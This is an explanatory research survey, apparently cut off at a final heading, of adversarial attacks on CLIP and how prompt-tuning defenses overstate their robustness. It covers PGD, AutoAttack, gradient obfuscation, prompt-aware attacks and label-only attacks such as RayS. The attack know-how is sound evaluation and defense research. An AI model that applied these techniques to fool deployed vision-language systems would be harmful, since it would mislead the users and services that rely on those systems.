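# Adaptive attacks and overstated robustness in prompt-based defenses of CLIP

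## How can a prompt defend CLIP, and what does a robustness score measure?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well text fits an image. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on about 400 million image-text pairs in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It can classify images using only a list of class names, with no further training, which is called zero-shot classification. CLIP is also the vision component of larger systems such as LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures, so its faults carry over to them.

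An attacker can make CLIP choose the wrong class by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the prompt while leaving CLIP's weights fixed. The prompt is the short text around each class name, or a set of learned numbers that replaces that text. The published gains in robustness are often large, but how far we can trust them depends on how hard the researchers tried to break their own defense.

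### How CLIP labels an image

CLIP has two encoders. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, its embedding, and the text encoder does the same for a sentence such as "a photo of a dog". To classify a picture, the user writes one sentence per class and compares each text embedding with the image embedding by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities:

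$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(\cos(z_x,t_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\cos(z_x,t_j)/\tau\right)}$$

Here z_x is the image embedding, t_i is the text embedding of class i, and τ is the temperature, which sets how sharply the probabilities change with small differences in similarity. Radford and colleagues let CLIP learn τ during training but kept it from scaling the similarities by more than 100. The zero-shot formula in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses this factor of 100, so τ = 0.01.

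The temperature matters because the similarities lie close together. Take a picture of a dog and three classes, with invented but plausible numbers:

| Class text | Similarity, original image | Probability | Similarity, altered image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.270 | 88% | 0.255 | 27% |
| a photo of a cat | 0.250 | 12% | 0.265 | 73% |
| a photo of a bee | 0.220 | 0.6% | 0.220 | 0.8% |

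Without the factor of 100, the original image would get 34%, 33% and 32%. With it, a similarity lead of 0.02 gives a fairly confident prediction of "dog". The right half of the table shows that an attacker can change the prediction to "cat" with two shifts of 0.015 in similarity.

Even ordinary changes to a prompt's wording affect CLIP's accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image dataset with 1,000 classes, by 1.3 percentage points over the bare class name. They describe the text embeddings as the weights of a linear classifier on top of the image encoder, so changing the prompt changes the classifier.

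### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is an image altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. For CLIP, *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) defines an image z as adversarial for an image x with label y if the class with the highest cosine similarity to z differs from y, and no pixel value in z differs from its counterpart in x by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and a common image file stores 256 levels per color channel, so ε = 1/255 lets the attacker move each value by one level.

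Changing each pixel by at most one intensity level (ε = 1/255) is enough to make undefended CLIP fail almost completely. In *TAPT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked it at this strength on eleven datasets, using AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks described below. Average accuracy fell to 0.1% with both image encoders they tried. Schlarmann and colleagues call the original CLIP "completely non-robust".

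### What a learned prompt changes

*One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the words "a photo of a" in CLIP's text prompt with learned vectors, each 512 numbers long. These go into the text encoder in place of word embeddings. All classes can share the same vectors, or each class can have its own. The vectors need not mean anything. For a prompt learned on a dataset of textures, the nearest real words included "soil", "methodology" and "popefrancis".

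A visual prompt can be a fixed pattern added to an image's pixels, or a few extra learned vectors that the image encoder processes along with the image patches. Some methods learn both text and visual prompts, either separately or with the two tied to each other. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) ties them by computing the text prompt from the visual one with a learned linear map.

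A text prompt changes the class vectors but not the embedding of the altered image. In the example above, it would have to make that embedding once again more similar to the dog's vector than to the cat's. A visual prompt changes how the model maps pixels to an embedding, so the same pixel changes may move the embedding somewhere else. In both cases, the attacker can design a new attack against the prompted model, and much of the dispute over these defenses is about whether anyone tested them against such attacks.

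Ordinary prompt learning aims at accuracy on clean images. Adversarial prompt tuning trains on attacked images instead, and its objective puts one optimization inside another:

$$\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,P,\,y)\right]$$

P is the prompt, δ is the change to the pixels, and L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. For the dog above, the loss is 0.13 on the original image and 1.32 on the altered one. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the pixel change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization then adjusts the prompt to lower the loss on the attacked images, while CLIP's weights stay frozen.

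For each training batch, Li and colleagues took three attack steps against the current prompt, then updated the prompt's vectors. They also tried computing the attacks once, against the fixed text "a photo of a", and reusing them. With 16 training images per class and a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked images) was 12.3% with reused attacks and 20.2% with fresh ones. *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) bases its whole method on a similar shortcut. It attacks the image encoder once, stores the resulting embeddings, and fits the text prompt to them without using the image encoder again. This takes very little compute, but the training attacks never target the prompt being learned.

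The main appeal of prompt-based defenses is that they train few parameters and need little data. One shared learned word has 512 parameters, while the text encoder in the basic version of CLIP has 63 million. Li and colleagues report that adding this one word raised average accuracy by 13 points and robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 by 8.5 points over hand-written prompts. Zhou and colleagues trained on 16 images per ImageNet class, about 1% of the dataset, and report robustness on other datasets comparable to that of earlier methods trained on all of ImageNet.

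In Li and colleagues' results, prompt tuning saves less training than it appears to, because they started with an image encoder that TeCoA had already made robust. TeCoA retrains the encoder's weights on attacked ImageNet images. When they trained prompts with the standard CLIP encoder instead, robustness did not improve over hand-written prompts, and some training runs collapsed. They suggest that a prompt has too few adjustable numbers to make up for an encoder that vulnerable.

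Retraining all the weights may also take less computation than the prompt-tuning papers suggest. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the amount prohibitive, but Schlarmann and colleagues made a robust CLIP encoder with about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. Computation is a stronger reason to avoid full retraining when models are much larger.

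Chen and colleagues also found that as adversarial prompt tuning goes on, the loss on attacked images of new classes rises, while the loss on attacked images of the training classes stays flat or falls. CLIP is meant to let users name new classes at will, so a robustness score on the training classes measures only part of the robustness they need.

Test-time prompt tuning needs no labeled data from the user's task. The defender makes many randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image, keeps those on which CLIP is most confident, and adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy of their average prediction, making it less spread out across the classes. The defender then classifies the image with the adjusted prompt and usually resets the prompt before the next image. TAPT, the method of Wang and colleagues, also moves the statistics of the image's internal features toward values computed in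 advance on ImageNet. The final prompt therefore depends on the image, including any changes the attacker made to it.

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides existing defenses into weight retraining, adversarial prompt tuning with frozen encoders, and test-time defenses.

### How researchers attack

Most robustness scores come from projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker starts from the image, often with a little random noise added, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which shows whether raising or lowering that pixel makes the model more wrong. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any that have strayed outside the budget, and repeats:

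$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\left(x_k+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_k)\right)$$

The step size is η, and Π is the projection that pulls the image back within the perturbation limit. The number in a name like PGD-100 is the number of steps. Li and colleagues used PGD-100 for their evaluation, with a step size of ε/4 and a random start.

PGD takes little compute and often works well, but it can fail without any visible sign. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many failures to two causes. One is the fixed step size, which must be chosen by hand and may suit one model but not another. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks toward zero, and finite precision may round it to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction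 to follow. On one published defense for small images, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD had almost no effect. When Croce and Hein divided the model's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, the same attack gave a far more accurate estimate of its robustness. CLIP may be prone to the same problem because it multiplies its similarities by 100 before the softmax.

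Their remedy was AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR uses the same procedure with another loss, the difference of logits ratio. This divides the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival by the gap between the first and third highest scores. For the clean dog image the ratio is (27 − 25)/(27 − 22) = 0.4, and it remains 0.4 however one rescales the scores, so an overconfident model cannot flatten it.
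- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, where PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed budget.
- Square uses no gradients at all. It tries random square-shaped changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right against all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten percentage points lower. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense and did not claim that passing it proves the defense is robust.

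### Why the score is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so researchers report the share that the model still labels correctly after a particular attack, which searches for changes that cause errors. Any error the attack finds is real, but it may miss others, so the reported score is either equal to or higher than the true one. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that attacks which fall short of the worst case may give a false sense of security.

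In Wang and colleagues' tests on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, using PGD alone would have overstated the robustness of undefended CLIP by about 21 percentage points. The version with the ViT-B/16 image encoder kept 21.3% accuracy under PGD-100 at ε = 1/255, but 0.0% under AutoAttack at the same ε.

A reported gain is even less certain, because it is the difference between two upper bounds. Suppose a baseline and a defended model both have a true robust accuracy of 10%. If the attack is close to fully effective on the baseline but much weaker on the defended model, the measured accuracies might be 12% and 30%. The paper would then report a gain of 18 points even though the defense added no robustness. A good score alone therefore doesn't show whether a defense is robust or just awkward to attack.

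### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Defenses that are awkward to attack usually obfuscate gradients, which means the gradients do not help the attacker although adversarial images still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three sources of this problem. A defense may contain a step with no usable derivative, make random choices so that a gradient computed on one run misleads on the next, or chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back to the pixels. They examined nine defenses from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They used BPDA, which replaces the troublesome step with a simple approximation when computing gradients, and EoT, which averages gradients over the random choices.

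Test-time prompt tuning could produce all three kinds of obfuscation because it crops at random, discards some of the crops by a hard cutoff, and runs an optimization before it predicts. This is a good reason to check any given method for obfuscation, though not proof that the method has it.

Athalye and colleagues listed some symptoms to check for. A one-step attack should never beat a many-step one, because many steps allow a finer search. A black-box attack, which sees only the model's outputs or works from another model, should never beat a white-box attack, which has full access to the weights and gradients, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. If either happens, the stronger attack's search has got stuck. Other symptoms are that random sampling finds adversarial images where gradients found none, that a larger budget does not help the attacker, and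 that an attack with no budget limit still fails on some images. Athalye and colleagues caution that checking for these symptoms may miss some cases.

One of these symptoms, a black-box attack that lowers accuracy more than a white-box one, appears in the results for undefended CLIP. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite photographs, the ViT-B/16 version kept 6.0% accuracy under white-box PGD-100 but 0.3% under DI, the black-box attack Wang and colleagues used. No defense was hiding the gradients, so the fault must lie with the PGD run, perhaps in its loss or step size. The symptom shows that a number is wrong, but finding the cause takes further work.

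An attack's target matters as much as its search method. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes altered images on one model and tries them on another, for instance on CLIP with a hand-written prompt and then on CLIP with a learned one. Any image that fools the second model is a real failure, so the score is still a valid upper bound, but it may be very loose because the attacker didn't search for the defended model's own weak points. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defense works and targets the whole defended system, including any randomness or optimization at test time. A strong attack such as AutoAttack is not necessarily adaptive. Croce and colleagues, whose lead author also created AutoAttack, note that it was not designed for defenses that adapt at test time.

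A reported gain from a prompt defense can therefore shrink in four ways:

1. Someone runs a stronger attack, such as AutoAttack where the authors ran only PGD.
2. Someone allows a larger budget. Every change within 1/255 is also within 4/255, so true robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as ε grows, and a prompt that helps at the smaller budget may do little at the larger one.
3. The attacker learns the prompt. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the full weights of both encoders but does not know that anyone has tuned the prompt.
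4. The attacker targets the adaptation itself, and chooses pixel changes that still fool CLIP after the defender has adjusted the prompt to the altered image.

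## Does the attacker need to know the learned prompt?

An attacker targeting a prompted CLIP must choose which prompt to use in the loss, either the one the defender learned or a stand-in such as "a photo of a". This choice can greatly change the measured robustness. For one CLIP defense, using the stand-in raised it by more than ten points. For some ordinary vision transformers with learned prompts, leaving the prompt out of the attack raised it from 1% to 88%.

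### Where the prompt enters the gradient

The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, this is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_x L = J(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L$$

J(x) is the Jacobian of the image encoder, which records how each number in the embedding z responds to each pixel. The other factor, ∇_z L, is the direction in which the embedding must move to raise the loss. If we treat similarity as a plain dot product and write y for the correct class, that direction is

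$$\nabla_z L=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_i p_i\,t_i-t_y\Big)$$

For a picture of a dog and only two classes, dog and cat, this reduces to a multiple of t_cat − t_dog, so the attacker pushes the image embedding along the difference between the two class embeddings. A text prompt changes the class embeddings, and therefore this direction, but not J(x).

Now suppose the attacker has the wrong template. Let d be the difference vector under the defender's prompt and d′ the difference vector under the attacker's. If the attacker moves the embedding a distance s along d′, the dog's lead over the cat in the defended model shrinks by

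$$s\,\lVert d\rVert\,\cos(d,d')$$

The cosine is 1 when the attacker uses the defender's own prompt. If it is 0.2, the same step reduces the lead by a fifth as much. In the dog example from the previous section, "dog" led "cat" by 0.020, and an attack that reduced the lead by 0.030 changed the prediction to "cat". At a cosine of 0.2, the reduction is only 0.006, so "dog" still leads by 0.014. With two classes, its probability falls from 88% to 80%.

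But the attacker may have damage to spare. If the encoder is so fragile that the pixel budget allows a shift of 0.200 with the right prompt, then a fifth of that is 0.040. The lead becomes −0.020, and the attack succeeds with the wrong template. How much the prompt matters therefore depends on how far the attacker can move the embedding in the first place. (The factor of a fifth is exact only in embedding space. The attacker moves pixels, and the encoder may respond more strongly in some directions than in others.)

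Anything the class texts have in common cancels out of the difference between their embeddings. Rewording "a photo of a" as "an image of a" probably shifts the dog and cat embeddings in much the same way, so it should weaken the attack only a little. Li and colleagues tested this with six templates, four in ordinary English and two made of random letters or digits. They used each template to attack CLIP while it classified with each of the six, and averaged the results over eleven datasets. They evidently used the encoder hardened with TeCoA, since the scores match those they report for it at ε = 4/255.

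When the attacker and the model both used "a photo of a", robust accuracy was 10.40%. Attacking with "an image of a" raised it by only 0.19 points, and the random letters raised it by 3.21. Across the whole grid, a mismatched template raised robust accuracy by at most 3.26 points. The model's own template produced the strongest attack in five of the six cases and was within 0.06 points of the strongest in the sixth.

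A visual prompt changes the other factor, the image encoder's Jacobian, because it adds learned vectors inside the encoder that change how the embedding depends on the pixels. An attacker who computes gradients on the encoder without these vectors may know exactly where the embedding should go and still choose pixel changes that send it somewhere else. This error can be much larger than the error from a wrong template, and no single cosine between class vectors measures it.

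### ADAPT: prompts in ordinary vision transformers

*ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measurement of that error. It tests ordinary vision transformers rather than CLIP. These models have no text encoder, and a trained linear layer assigns the class. The prompts are learned vectors placed beside the image patches, either at the input only or in every layer, while most of the network stays frozen. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

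Eskandar and colleagues combined prompt tuning with two established defenses, standard adversarial training and TRADES, which rewards accuracy on clean images and penalizes any change in the prediction under attack. They first attacked the resulting models using gradients computed without the prompt, with ten-step PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They then repeated the PGD attack with the prompt included. The table gives accuracy in percent.

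| Training | Tuned parts | Clean | PGD without prompt | FGSM without prompt | PGD with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Prompts at the input | 93.21 | 87.62 | 78.92 | 1.15 |
| Adversarial training | Prompts in every layer, patch embedding | 94.84 | 90.30 | 82.49 | 3.04 |
| TRADES | Prompts at the input | 89.79 | 84.87 | 79.65 | 1.01 |
| TRADES | Prompts in every layer, patch embedding | 92.64 | 89.65 | 85.93 | 3.17 |

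The patch embedding is the layer that turns each square of the image into a vector. All four models also have a newly trained linear classifier.

The first row shows 93% accuracy on clean images and 88% on attacked ones, which would have been a remarkable result for a defense that trains about 1% or less of a network's parameters. When the attacker includes the prompt in the gradient computation, accuracy on attacked images falls to 1%. One-step FGSM also reduced accuracy more than ten-step PGD in every row, which was a warning sign even before the prompt-aware test.

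Eskandar and colleagues call this gradient obfuscation. That's a loose use of the term, since following the prompted model's own gradients brought accuracy down to 1.15%. The attack that failed had used the gradients of the network without its prompt, so it was a transfer attack. This could also explain why one step did better than ten, since each further step fits the altered image more closely to the unprompted network.

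Eskandar and colleagues suggest that the established methods had trained their prompts on attacks that were also computed from the frozen network without the prompt. If so, each prompt learned to undo one particular kind of pixel change, and the prompt-free test used more of the same kind, which further inflated the measured robustness.

Their remedy, ADAPT, puts the prompt into the attack during training, as in the objective for adversarial prompt tuning in the previous section. With θ_p for the prompt and f for the network, the training loss is

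$$L_{ADAPT}=L\big(f(\theta_p,x),\,y\big)+\lambda\,L_{adv}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and λ sets the weight of the second. They tried two options for L_adv, the cross-entropy loss on the altered image and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions on the altered and clean images. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The attack uses cross-entropy in both cases.

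They also ran attacks that need no gradients from the defended model. RayS queries the model and needs only the label it returns. AdaEA is a transfer attack that computes altered images on a group of other models. Here are the CIFAR-10 results in percent, for models with prompts in every layer and a retrained patch embedding, beside a network with all its weights retrained:

| Defense | Clean | PGD with prompt | AutoAttack | RayS | AdaEA |
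|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, prompts | 94.84 | 3.04 | 1.70 | 5.06 | 66.55 |
| TRADES, prompts | 92.64 | 3.17 | 4.20 | 11.71 | 66.27 |
| ADAPT, cross-entropy | 79.05 | 38.27 | 19.90 | 43.05 | 58.21 |
| ADAPT, KL divergence | 68.43 | 40.21 | 18.05 | 40.09 | 52.06 |
| TRADES, all weights | 84.02 | 54.19 | 36.48 | 56.78 | 61.73 |

An attacker who can send images to the model with adversarially trained prompts and see its answers doesn't need to know the prompt. As the RayS column shows, RayS reduced this model's accuracy to 5.06% without access to the learned vectors, almost as low as PGD did with full knowledge of them. PGD without the prompt left accuracy at 90.30%.

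The transfer attack AdaEA ranks the defenses in the wrong order. Adversarially trained prompts score highest at 66.55%, ahead of the fully retrained network at 61.73% and both versions of ADAPT. But these prompts nearly always fail when the attacker knows them, so AdaEA scores are a misleading basis for choosing a defense.

ADAPT improves on those prompts, but PGD overstates its robustness too. The cross-entropy version's robust accuracy falls from 38.27% under prompt-aware PGD to 19.90% under AutoAttack, and the KL version's falls from 40.21% to 18.05%. The abstract reports robust accuracy of about 40% and describes it as competitive with retraining the whole network. Under AutoAttack, ADAPT reaches a little over half the robust accuracy of full retraining. With the prompt in the gradient, an attack optimizes against the right function, but its search can still be too weak to find adversarial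 examples that exist.

On another dataset, Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), ADAPT's lead over the older method MART disappears. MART is a variant of TRADES that puts more weight on misclassified training images. With prompts, it scored 17.35% under PGD, 14.03% under PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss (CW) and 19.36% under AutoAttack. The CW score is the tightest bound because it is the lowest. AutoAttack must have missed some images that CW broke. The tightest bound for ADAPT with cross-entropy is 13.81%, from AutoAttack. The two methods are therefore about level in measured robustness, although ADAPT has much better clean accuracy, at 59.95% against 44.20%.

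Part of ADAPT's robustness also comes from retraining the patch embedding rather than from prompts. On CIFAR-10 with the cross-entropy loss, accuracy under prompt-aware PGD was 15.24% with prompts at the input, 26.75% with prompts in every layer, and 38.27% when the patch embedding was retrained as well. That layer accounts for roughly 590,000 of the 820,000 tuned parameters. Although ADAPT tunes far fewer parameters than adversarial training of the whole network, it took longer to train, at 18 hours compared with 11.

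### Which CLIP defenses faced their own prompt

Whether the same collapse threatens CLIP's prompt defenses depends on how their authors built the attacks. Three methods cover the main possibilities.

| Method | Where the learned prompt sits | Prompt in the training attack? | Prompt in the test attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPT | Text encoder | No | Not in PGD; not stated for AutoAttack |
| APT | Text encoder | Yes | Yes |
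| CAPT | Text and image encoders | Yes | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues test their method, AdvPT, against an attacker who does not know that the prompt has been tuned. Their main attack is 40-step PGD with a large budget, ε = 16/255. It uses no text and pushes the image embedding away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. On a dataset of flower species, AdvPT raised accuracy under this attack from 6.4% to 37.4% with the ViT-B/16 encoder.

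This attack is weak even against undefended CLIP. With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, CLIP kept 50.3% accuracy on a dataset of pet breeds, compared with 0.0% under AutoAttack. This may be because the formula for the attack direction includes no text, so the attack has no information about how the class texts differ. An embedding can move far without crossing into another class if it doesn't move along those differences. AutoAttack does use the text, but Zhang and colleagues do not state which prompt they gave it. An attacker who knew nothing of prompt tuning would have used the handwritten one.

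AdvPT shares the flaw that made the adversarially trained prompts fail in the ADAPT experiments, because Zhang and colleagues trained its prompt on images from the same kind of text-free attack that they used in the main test. But this flaw alone doesn't mean AdvPT would collapse to 1%. Its prompt is in the text encoder and leaves the image encoder's Jacobian unchanged, so the attacker's gradients cannot be wrong in the way they were for Eskandar and colleagues.

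Li and colleagues ran the closest thing to a prompt-aware test of AdvPT's recipe. They trained prompts on reused attacks, then tested them against attacks that used the learned prompt. Robust accuracy was 12.3%, compared with 10.3% for handwritten prompts on the same hardened encoder. That two-point gain is much smaller than AdvPT's published gains of 13 to 39 points. The comparison is not exact, because Li and colleagues used a smaller budget and their reused attacks, unlike AdvPT's, contained text. AdvPT also uses the standard CLIP encoder, on which Li and colleagues found no gain from prompt tuning. These results suggest that a prompt-aware attack would probably remove most of AdvPT's advantage, but they don't measure that directly.

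The robustness evidence for APT, Li and colleagues' own method, is much stronger. They attacked the current prompt throughout training and the final prompt in testing. They also tested the effect of using a stand-in prompt instead, on models that had 16 learned vectors and were trained on all the available images, at ε = 4/255.

| Prompt in the attack | Robust accuracy, vectors shared by all classes | Robust accuracy, separate vectors per class |
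|---|---|---|
| The learned prompt | 24.76% | 27.05% |
| "a photo of a" | 35.30% | 42.09% |
| Random letters | 37.92% | 44.17% |

Attacking with a stand-in template instead of the learned prompt overstates robustness here by 10.5 to 17 points, several times the largest penalty among the handwritten templates. This fits the geometry, since a wording change that affects all class texts alike mostly cancels out, while training moves the class texts relative to one another. Separate vectors for each class allow more of that movement. Handwritten prompts scored 10.34% when attacked with their own wording, so APT with shared vectors gains 14 points over them in the prompt-aware test. If the attack on APT had used "a photo of a", the gain would have appeared to be 25 points.

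The ADAPT failure does not carry over to APT. APT's published scores already come from the attack that broke the other prompts, and that attack is stronger against APT than attacks using any stand-in prompt, as expected. PGD did miss some errors, since AutoAttack lowered the score with shared vectors from 24.76% to 19.69%, but it missed them because its search was weak, not because it lacked the learned prompt.

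CAPT is the most similar of the three to ADAPT because it has learned vectors in the first nine layers of both encoders. In *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024) include both sets of vectors in the loss their attack maximizes. They use PGD for training and testing, with 100 steps in the tests. If their test code follows the published algorithm, they have already tested CAPT against an attacker who knows the prompt, and we can't infer from the ADAPT result that CAPT's robustness would collapse.

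The size of CAPT's gains still calls for some caution. At ε = 4/255 with 16 training images per class, Yang and colleagues report 21.73% robust accuracy on ImageNet, against 12.17% for APT with shared vectors. Clean accuracy also rises, from 40.78% to 60.98%. CAPT and the KL version of ADAPT both train with ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image plus a penalty when the altered image gets a different prediction. CAPT also pulls the predictions toward those of the original, frozen CLIP on the clean image. The KL version of ADAPT lost more than half its PGD score under AutoAttack. CAPT would not necessarily do the same, but the similarity makes 100 steps of PGD weak evidence for a lead of nearly ten points.

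Both papers use a fourth method, adversarial visual prompting (AVP), as a baseline. It adds a learned pattern to the border of the image. Both Li and colleagues and Yang and colleagues describe its training attacks as independent of that pattern, the same omission as in the prompts that Eskandar and colleagues broke. An attacker who knew the pattern could not lower AVP's robust accuracy much, because it was only 13.1% at ε = 4/255 even with all the training data, less than three points above handwritten prompts. But AVP may be an unfairly weak baseline, because APT and CAPT were trained on attacks that took their own prompts into account and AVP was not.

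### Can the defender keep the prompt secret?

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *R-TPT* that real attackers never see the prompt, because they work from openly available models and don't know what algorithm the victim runs. Their defense adjusts the prompt for each test image, so they compute the attacks on CLIP before any adjustment. Li and colleagues give this argument some support, concluding that attackers need the model's prompt to build a strong attack.

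Sheng and colleagues' own experiment weakens the argument that hiding the prompt's wording protects the model. The attacker used six different templates, including "a photo of a", "a toy" and "art of the", against CLIP with a ResNet50 image encoder on a dataset of textures, at ε = 1/255. Undefended CLIP failed under all six. If hiding the wording gave any protection, CLIP's users could get it just by rephrasing their templates.

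The two papers used different encoders, which explains why they seem to disagree about how much the prompt matters. Li and colleagues tested an encoder hardened with TeCoA, where an attacker can move the embedding only a short way and so has to aim the attack well. Sheng and colleagues used standard CLIP, where even a small budget moves the embedding so far (the 0.200 shift in the two-class example) that a badly aimed attack still succeeds. A secret prompt therefore helps most when the encoder is already robust and least on CLIP as released, where a prompt defense would be most useful.

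The six templates, however, are all short English phrases rather than learned prompts. The experiment shows that changing the wording does not make CLIP more robust, but it does not show that an attacker doesn't need the learned prompt when the defender uses one. The ten-point gap for APT suggests that knowing the prompt does matter when the encoder is hardened.

Even there, secrecy is unreliable protection. APT's shared prompt is 16 vectors of 512 numbers, 8,192 in all, and anyone who obtains a copy of the model also obtains the prompt. An attacker who knows the method but not the prompt could train a substitute on the same public dataset, and attacking with that substitute would be a more realistic test than attacking with "a photo of a". The RayS result means that an attacker may need only the labels the system returns. RayS must query the defended model for every image, so a defender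 could try to limit queries, but then the protection would come from the limit rather than the prompt.

A score from a prompt-free attack does measure robustness, but only against someone who has just the public CLIP and never queries the target. Zhang et al. and Sheng et al. both state this assumption. Comparing such a score with one from a prompt-aware attack is misleading. AdvPT's 37.4% on flowers looks better than APT's 24.76% average over eleven datasets, but APT's attacker had the prompt, while AdvPT's had no text at all.

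## How much of a fixed prompt's robustness survives AutoAttack and larger perturbations?

On the standard CLIP encoder, fixed prompts that include a visual prompt keep part of their robustness under AutoAttack, while text prompts alone keep almost none. In one set of comparable results at ε = 1/255, prompts with a visual component averaged 21 to 23% robust accuracy under PGD and 11 to 17% under AutoAttack. At 4/255, the highest average in the results below is about 11%, measured with two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

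### Why PGD misses errors

Papers on prompt defenses often train against 2-step PGD and test against 100-step PGD. The test can be less thorough than its step count suggests, because each step can be as large as the whole perturbation budget. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models*, test with steps of 1/255 at ε = 1/255. If the attack starts from the original image, each pixel value can then change only by −1/255, 0 or +1/255.

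Suppose the loss peaks when a pixel has moved 0.4 of the way to its limit. PGD jumps to the limit, where the gradient points back, so it returns to zero and repeats this for the remaining steps. APGD halves its step when progress stalls, so it can get close to the peak. Long steps do no harm if the loss keeps rising all the way to the limit. (An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so some of the fractional changes APGD finds at 1/255 may stop working once the attacker saves the image.)

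PGD also usually uses a single loss, cross-entropy, which weights each wrong class by its current probability. Because CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, a class that trails the runner-up by 0.05 in similarity gets only e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the runner-up's weight. PGD therefore pushes almost entirely toward the runner-up, even when another class would be easier to reach. AutoAttack's FAB looks for the nearest boundary with any class, so it has a better chance of finding that easier class.

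### When softmax saturation matters

Croce and Hein's other concern was that cross-entropy gradients shrink on a confident model. Take a picture of a dog whose similarity to "dog" exceeds its similarity to "cat" by 0.1. The gap between the two scores after multiplication, called logits, is 10. With only these two classes, the probability of "dog" is 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.99995. The gradient with respect to the image embedding is

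$$\nabla_z L=\frac{1}{\tau}\,(1-p_{dog})\,(t_{cat}-t_{dog})$$

The factor 1 − p_dog is now 0.000045, compared with 0.12 when the model was 88% confident. The smaller factor doesn't affect PGD in exact arithmetic, because PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

Rounding can make the attack fail. Single-precision arithmetic (32-bit numbers) rounds the probability to exactly 1 once the logit gap passes about 17, a similarity gap of 0.17. Half precision (16-bit numbers), which saves memory, does so at a logit gap of about 8, so a similarity gap of 0.1 is already too large. In common implementations, the attack then loses the part of the gradient that pushes away from "dog". The part that pushes toward "cat" lasts until it also rounds to zero, at a logit gap of about 17 in half precision and near 100 in single precision, which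 is far beyond the usual range for CLIP. Gradients can also shrink on their way back through the encoder, so an attack may fail at somewhat smaller gaps than these.

AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids the problem because it contains no probabilities:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{s_y-\max_{i\ne y}s_i}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}}$$

Here s_y is the logit of the correct class, and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 30 for dog (the correct class), 20 for cat and 15 for bee, DLR is −10/15, or −0.67. If the cat logit rises slightly, DLR increases at a rate of 1/15, or 0.067, while cross-entropy increases at a rate of only 0.000045. The DLR gradient is about 1,500 times as large, so it is much less likely to round to zero.

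Saturation could therefore plausibly explain a failed attack in half precision or on an extremely confident model. For ordinary similarity gaps in single precision, the step size and the choice of loss are more likely causes.

### From PGD to AutoAttack at 1/255

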